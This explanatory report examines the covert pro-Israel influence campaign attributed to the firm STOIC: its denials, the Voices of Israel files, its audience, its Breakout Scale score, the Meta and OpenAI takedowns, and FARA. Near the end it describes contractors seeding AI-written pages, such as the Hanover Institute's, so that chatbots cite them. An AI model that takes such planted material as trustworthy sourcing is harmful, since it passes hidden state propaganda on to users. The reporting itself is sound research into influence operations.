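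Canadian officials were more cautious than the newspapers. The Star's *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign* quotes a spokesman for Global Affairs, Canada's foreign ministry, whose Rapid Response Mechanism monitors state-sponsored misinformation from abroad. He said the unit had looked into the allegations and corroborated "elements" of them, but had not been able to "decisively attribute" the campaign to a state. He would not say which elements.

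### The denials

The ministry told the Times that it had no part in the campaign and no connection to STOIC. Israel's embassy in Ottawa then gave The Canadian Press a joint statement in which the ministry and Voices of Israel said they "categorically deny any involvement in disinformation campaigns" and that neither had "any connection or collaborative activities with the company STOIC".

The first denial could be consistent with the campaign, since someone who commissioned fake accounts to spread accurate news reports, as this campaign sometimes did, could maintain that this was not disinformation. The second is much harder to reconcile with the newspapers' account. It could be literally true if an intermediary hired STOIC and the ministry meant only that it had no direct dealings with the firm, but that is speculation, and "any connection" ordinarily means more than that. The denial is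 also weak evidence of innocence, because a ministry that had chosen an outside operator for fear of exposure would be expected to deny involvement.

On X, Chikli, the minister, called the Times's reporter "fake" and the story "absolute lies whose purpose is harming Israel", and accused FakeReporter of "slander against IDF soldiers and the State of Israel". FakeReporter's published findings concerned STOIC and the websites, and Chikli did not dispute any of the technical evidence in his posts as quoted in the press.

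### The case against the Times story

JNS fairly identified the weakness in the Times story, which relied on anonymous sources and on documents that the newspaper "said it obtained". JNS also objected that the Times had "lumped Israel in" with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but left out that the newspaper's list of suspected sponsors of similar campaigns also included the United States.

In *'Absolute Lies'*, a longer piece in the Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper in New York, Stoll argued that the effort was neither secret nor covert, because the ministry had published a request for proposals for digital initiatives. The charge, however, was that the ministry paid for invented Americans to write to members of Congress, and a published request does not tell readers of a comment that its author does not exist. Stoll's argument would be a good answer to a different charge, that the ministry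 hid its interest in online advocacy. Stoll does not say that STOIC won work through the request, or explain how the campaign could have been open if, as the minister maintained, the ministry had nothing to do with it.

Stoll also complained that the Times had ignored Iranian, Russian and Chinese campaigns about the war. The story mentions all three countries, but only in a passage on similar efforts around the world, and it does not discuss their posts about Gaza. Stoll was right that the $15 billion in aid for Israel was part of a $95 billion package, most of which went to Ukraine. That is useful context for American policy, but it is not evidence about who paid STOIC.

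Stoll also objected that critics attack Israel for poor public relations when it does little online and for running an "influence campaign" when it does more. This objection does not address the fake accounts, which distinguished the campaign from ordinary advocacy. Stoll acknowledged that Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, had taken the report seriously. Oren wrote that the campaign, "if the report is true", broke American law, and he called on the government to investigate and dismiss those responsible.

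### The Voices of Israel files

In November 2026, thousands of files gave a fuller picture of how Israel paid outsiders for advocacy. A security flaw had left them open on the website of Voices of Israel, and Bartal and Al Magrebi (2026) used them in *Documents expose Israel’s state-funded propaganda network*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The files cover 2020 to mid-2024 and include proposals, budgets and registration papers from more than 140 organisations and individuals.

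Many of the applications came in response to a public call of 1 November 2023 for an "emergency fund" under the title "Winning the war on narrative". Applicants had to find a private donor for half the cost of a project, and Voices of Israel would pay the rest. Some applicants wanted to influence American campuses and elected officials. Others proposed editing Wikipedia or filming pro-Palestinian activists with hidden cameras. The call resembles the open tender that Stoll mentioned, although Stoll attributed that tender to the ministry itself.

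Most of the files are requests for money, and Bartal and Al Magrebi write that in most cases they lack clear proof that an application succeeded. But a few dozen official documents from 2023 and 2024 state that the company intended to enter a joint venture with an applicant. A 2024 investigation by the Israeli media watchdog The Seventh Eye also confirmed that Voices of Israel had funded at least some of the projects.

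The files support the background to the newspapers' claim by showing that a company working under the Diaspora ministry invited outsiders to shape foreign opinion during the war and received proposals aimed at American politicians. But the fund's existence is not evidence that the ministry hired STOIC. The fund advertised on a public website and required a private donor, which would be odd for a campaign the state wanted to be able to disown. It also opened in November, and according to the Times, STOIC's campaign had begun in October.

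## How many people did it reach, and what came after the takedowns?

The campaign attracted very few real followers. Meta, OpenAI and FakeReporter all published figures on its audience, but they counted different things.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of 11 Facebook Pages | About 500 | Franklin and colleagues |
| Members of one Facebook Group | Under 100 | Franklin and colleagues |
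| Followers of 32 Instagram accounts | About 2,000 | Franklin and colleagues |
| Followers on X, Facebook and Instagram together | Over 40,000 | FakeReporter, in the Times |
| Views of the only video on a YouTube channel | None | OpenAI's full report |

### Why the follower counts differ

FakeReporter's total covers all three platforms, but Meta's figures leave out X, where FakeReporter had found most of the accounts. Meta's figures also leave out anyone connected only to the 510 ordinary Facebook accounts it removed along with the Pages and the Group. Meta also counted each person once, even if they followed several of the Pages, whereas adding up each account's followers would count that person several times. The Times does not explain how FakeReporter reached its number.

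Even the larger count implies that each account had few followers. FakeReporter had listed 597 accounts on X and Facebook in March, so 40,000 followers would average about 67 per account. Meta's figures average about 60 followers per Instagram account and 45 per Facebook Page. The totals therefore probably differ mainly because they cover different numbers of accounts.

The Times cites Meta as saying that many of the 40,000 followers may have been bots, and the campaign had apparently bought followers from Vietnam. Hijacked accounts could also have kept followers who had signed up to hear from the previous owners.

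### Little support, some hostility

Meta removed the network "before they were able to gain engagement among authentic communities", according to Franklin and colleagues. They say the network was still early in building its audience, although the campaign had been running for about seven months. Some real people outside the network did see the comments and reply, often to call them propaganda, but Meta reports no sign that the comments persuaded them.

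Hundreds of accounts did not guarantee an audience. In the same report, Meta described a Bangladeshi network with only 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages. About 3.4 million accounts followed the Pages. Another covert Israeli operation also drew a larger audience than STOIC's. According to the Quincy Institute, the Israeli army's spokesperson unit posted videos from October 2023 to December 2024 under the guise of a news organisation called Fact Check, and a few of them drew hundreds of thousands of views.

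Meta and OpenAI have an interest in reporting that they caught an operation before it did much harm. FakeReporter had no such interest, but its executive director, Achiya Schatz, also told the Times that the campaign was "probably ineffective". DFRLab found that the fake accounts mostly interacted with other fake accounts, as Huo reported.

OpenAI also concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five operations it disrupted that spring. The models did let operators produce more text with fewer language errors.

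### A score of 2 out of 6

OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed for comparing influence operations as researchers discover them. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in 2020. The scale uses evidence that outsiders can observe, mainly where an operation's material spreads and who repeats it. It has six categories:

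1. The material spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it, taking it beyond social media.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

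OpenAI gave the campaign a 2, above the lowest category, because STOIC's operators were active on several platforms but OpenAI found no breakout into authentic communities on any of them. To score a 3, the campaign would have needed real communities on more than one platform to pick up its material. The hostile replies on Facebook presumably did not count, since their writers were rejecting the message rather than passing it on.

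*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale is less suitable for operations that can succeed without wide exposure, for example by building relationships within a community. STOIC's campaign may have been partly of this kind. A reply to a senator could have served its purpose if a single aide read it and mentioned it to the senator. The scale would not have captured this unless the senator then repeated the claim in public or acted on it. But an off-topic reply, such as a comment about Hamas under a post about fire safety, was unlikely to impress an aide.

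### The cost per follower

The campaign's reported budget was about $2 million. That comes to about $50 for each of the 40,000 followers in FakeReporter's figures, or about $770 for each of the roughly 2,600 followers and members in Meta's.

Both results are rough. The $2 million was a budget, possibly a maximum, and actual spending is unknown. If the campaign spent less, both results would be lower, but if many followers were bots, each real follower cost more. The $770 is probably too high for the campaign as a whole, because the budget presumably also covered X, whose followers Meta did not count. Some accounts also posted about India or the Histadrut, so a few of their followers may have come from work for other clients.

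A larger problem is that the operators put much of their effort into replies under other people's posts. Anyone reading the comments on a politician's page could see these replies without following a fake account, so the cost per follower is a poor measure of the cost per reader.

### Did any lawmaker notice?

The lawmakers' offices would know best whether anyone there read the replies. Representatives Ritchie Torres and Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Raphael Warnock did not respond to the Times's requests for comment. Neither the Times nor Huo quotes any of the other lawmakers the accounts targeted.

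It would be hard to trace any change in a lawmaker's position to the fake accounts. Torres already supported Israel. Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, two of the targets most critical of Israel, lost their Democratic primaries in 2024, but the lobby group AIPAC gave their challengers a combined $23 million, according to the Quincy Institute. That was more than eleven times the covert campaign's budget. Biden signed the military aid package while the accounts were calling for such aid, but the accounts had almost no audience, and the package had far more influential supporters.

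### After the takedowns

Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease and desist letter, which imposes no penalty by itself. OpenAI closed the accounts behind the operations and shared technical details with other companies, but said that in STOIC's case it had disrupted "the activity, not the company".

Neither company could remove posts from X or close the campaign's websites. On 5 June 2024 the Times reported that the campaign was still active on X, which did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The United Citizens for Canada website was also still online that day, according to the Canadian Press, and still had obvious grammatical mistakes, such as "UCC founded by worried citizens". By December, most of the original network's accounts had been suspended.

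That month DFRLab published its study of over fifty more X accounts with a possible but unproven connection to STOIC. The accounts were created in March, April and May, many in batches on the same day. If they were STOIC's, the firm kept adding accounts after DFRLab first reported on the earlier network in February.

The new accounts replied to President Biden as well as to Republicans. When Representative Elise Stefanik posted a video of herself questioning the president of Columbia University about antisemitic professors, at least four of the accounts replied with comments about campus safety. They also replied to two Canadian party leaders, Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives and Jagmeet Singh of the New Democratic Party.

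These accounts do not seem to have found much of an audience either. DFRLab used Meltwater, a social media monitoring tool, and counted 289 mentions of the hashtag #QatarBuysAmerica in April and May, and 66 of #QatarBuysUSA. That is about seven mentions for each account in the network, so the accounts could have produced all of them.

All the accounts had stopped posting by 28 May, and 43 of them were last active on that day. DFRLab says this happened "only days after" Meta and OpenAI confirmed that the STOIC network was inauthentic, but Meta published its report on 29 May and OpenAI on 30 May, so the public announcements cannot have caused the halt. Meta may have sent its letter before publishing, or OpenAI may have closed the operators' accounts before publishing, but neither company's report dates these steps. The fact that so many accounts stopped on the same day suggests a single operator,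 and the timing strengthens the suspicion that it was STOIC.

### Reactions in Israel, Canada and Washington

Michael Oren, the former ambassador who called for an Israeli investigation, described the campaign as "inappropriate interference in the internal politics of our most important ally" in a post quoted by Huo, and said it did Israel strategic damage in wartime. Schatz was not optimistic about the effect of the revelations, telling Huo that FakeReporter's earlier reports on Israeli influence campaigns had had little impact. Schatz said many Israelis felt under constant attack on social media, so "shooting back" seemed reasonable to them.

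The office of Dominic LeBlanc, Canada's minister for democratic institutions, did not respond on the day of the reports, according to CKOM. Global Affairs Canada corroborated parts of the allegations but did not attribute the campaign to a state. Chikli had caused some friction in Ottawa a year earlier by visiting Canada without following the usual diplomatic protocols.

Neither the Times nor Huo quotes anyone from the Biden administration or mentions an American investigation. Both stories appeared within two days of the revelations about the ministry, so they can't show whether an investigation followed.

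The campaign might have broken an American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). It requires people who try to influence American politics or public opinion at a foreign government's direction to register with the Justice Department and disclose their work and payments. The act covers activity within the United States, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a firm posting from Tel Aviv.

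Israeli officials had long been wary of FARA. According to the Quincy Institute, a leaked 2018 legal memo about the project that became Voices of Israel warned that registration would damage the reputations of American groups that took Israel's money and direction, and would subject them to onerous transparency requirements.

### Registered agents and chatbots

Israel has since run much larger persuasion campaigns in the United States, often through contractors registered under FARA. According to the Quincy Institute, the largest active contract, worth $46.5 million over a year, went to Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The contract is worth about 23 times the reported budget for STOIC's campaign. Israel's main targets are now young people, conservatives and Evangelical Christians, while STOIC's accounts focused on Black Democrats in Congress.

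Even with registration, people who see the material may not know who paid for it. Millions of Americans received text messages from "Emma", "Sarah" or "John" of a group called Friends for Peace. AI wrote the messages and Israel funded them, according to Ynetnews' *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Contractors now also write web pages for chatbots to find, since many chatbots search the web before they answer. Parscale's team built nine such websites, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The Hanover Institute, a supposed research centre with no named staff, published 124 reports in nine days in August, according to a Guardian count cited by Wullman (2026) in *124 reports in nine days*. Almost every headline was a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think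 Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Piro, the New York firm behind the institute's site, disclosed its work for Israel to the Justice Department, but the site originally claimed to have no external funding, according to Porath (2026) in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army*.

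Parscale's team says chatbots are using its material but has declined to release data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the team's sites, the answer cited none of the sites. By August, Israeli officials were admitting they had spent millions with unimpressive results, according to Wullman's Hebrew story, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026). In a Pew survey that Axios cited in April 2026, 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53% a year earlier.
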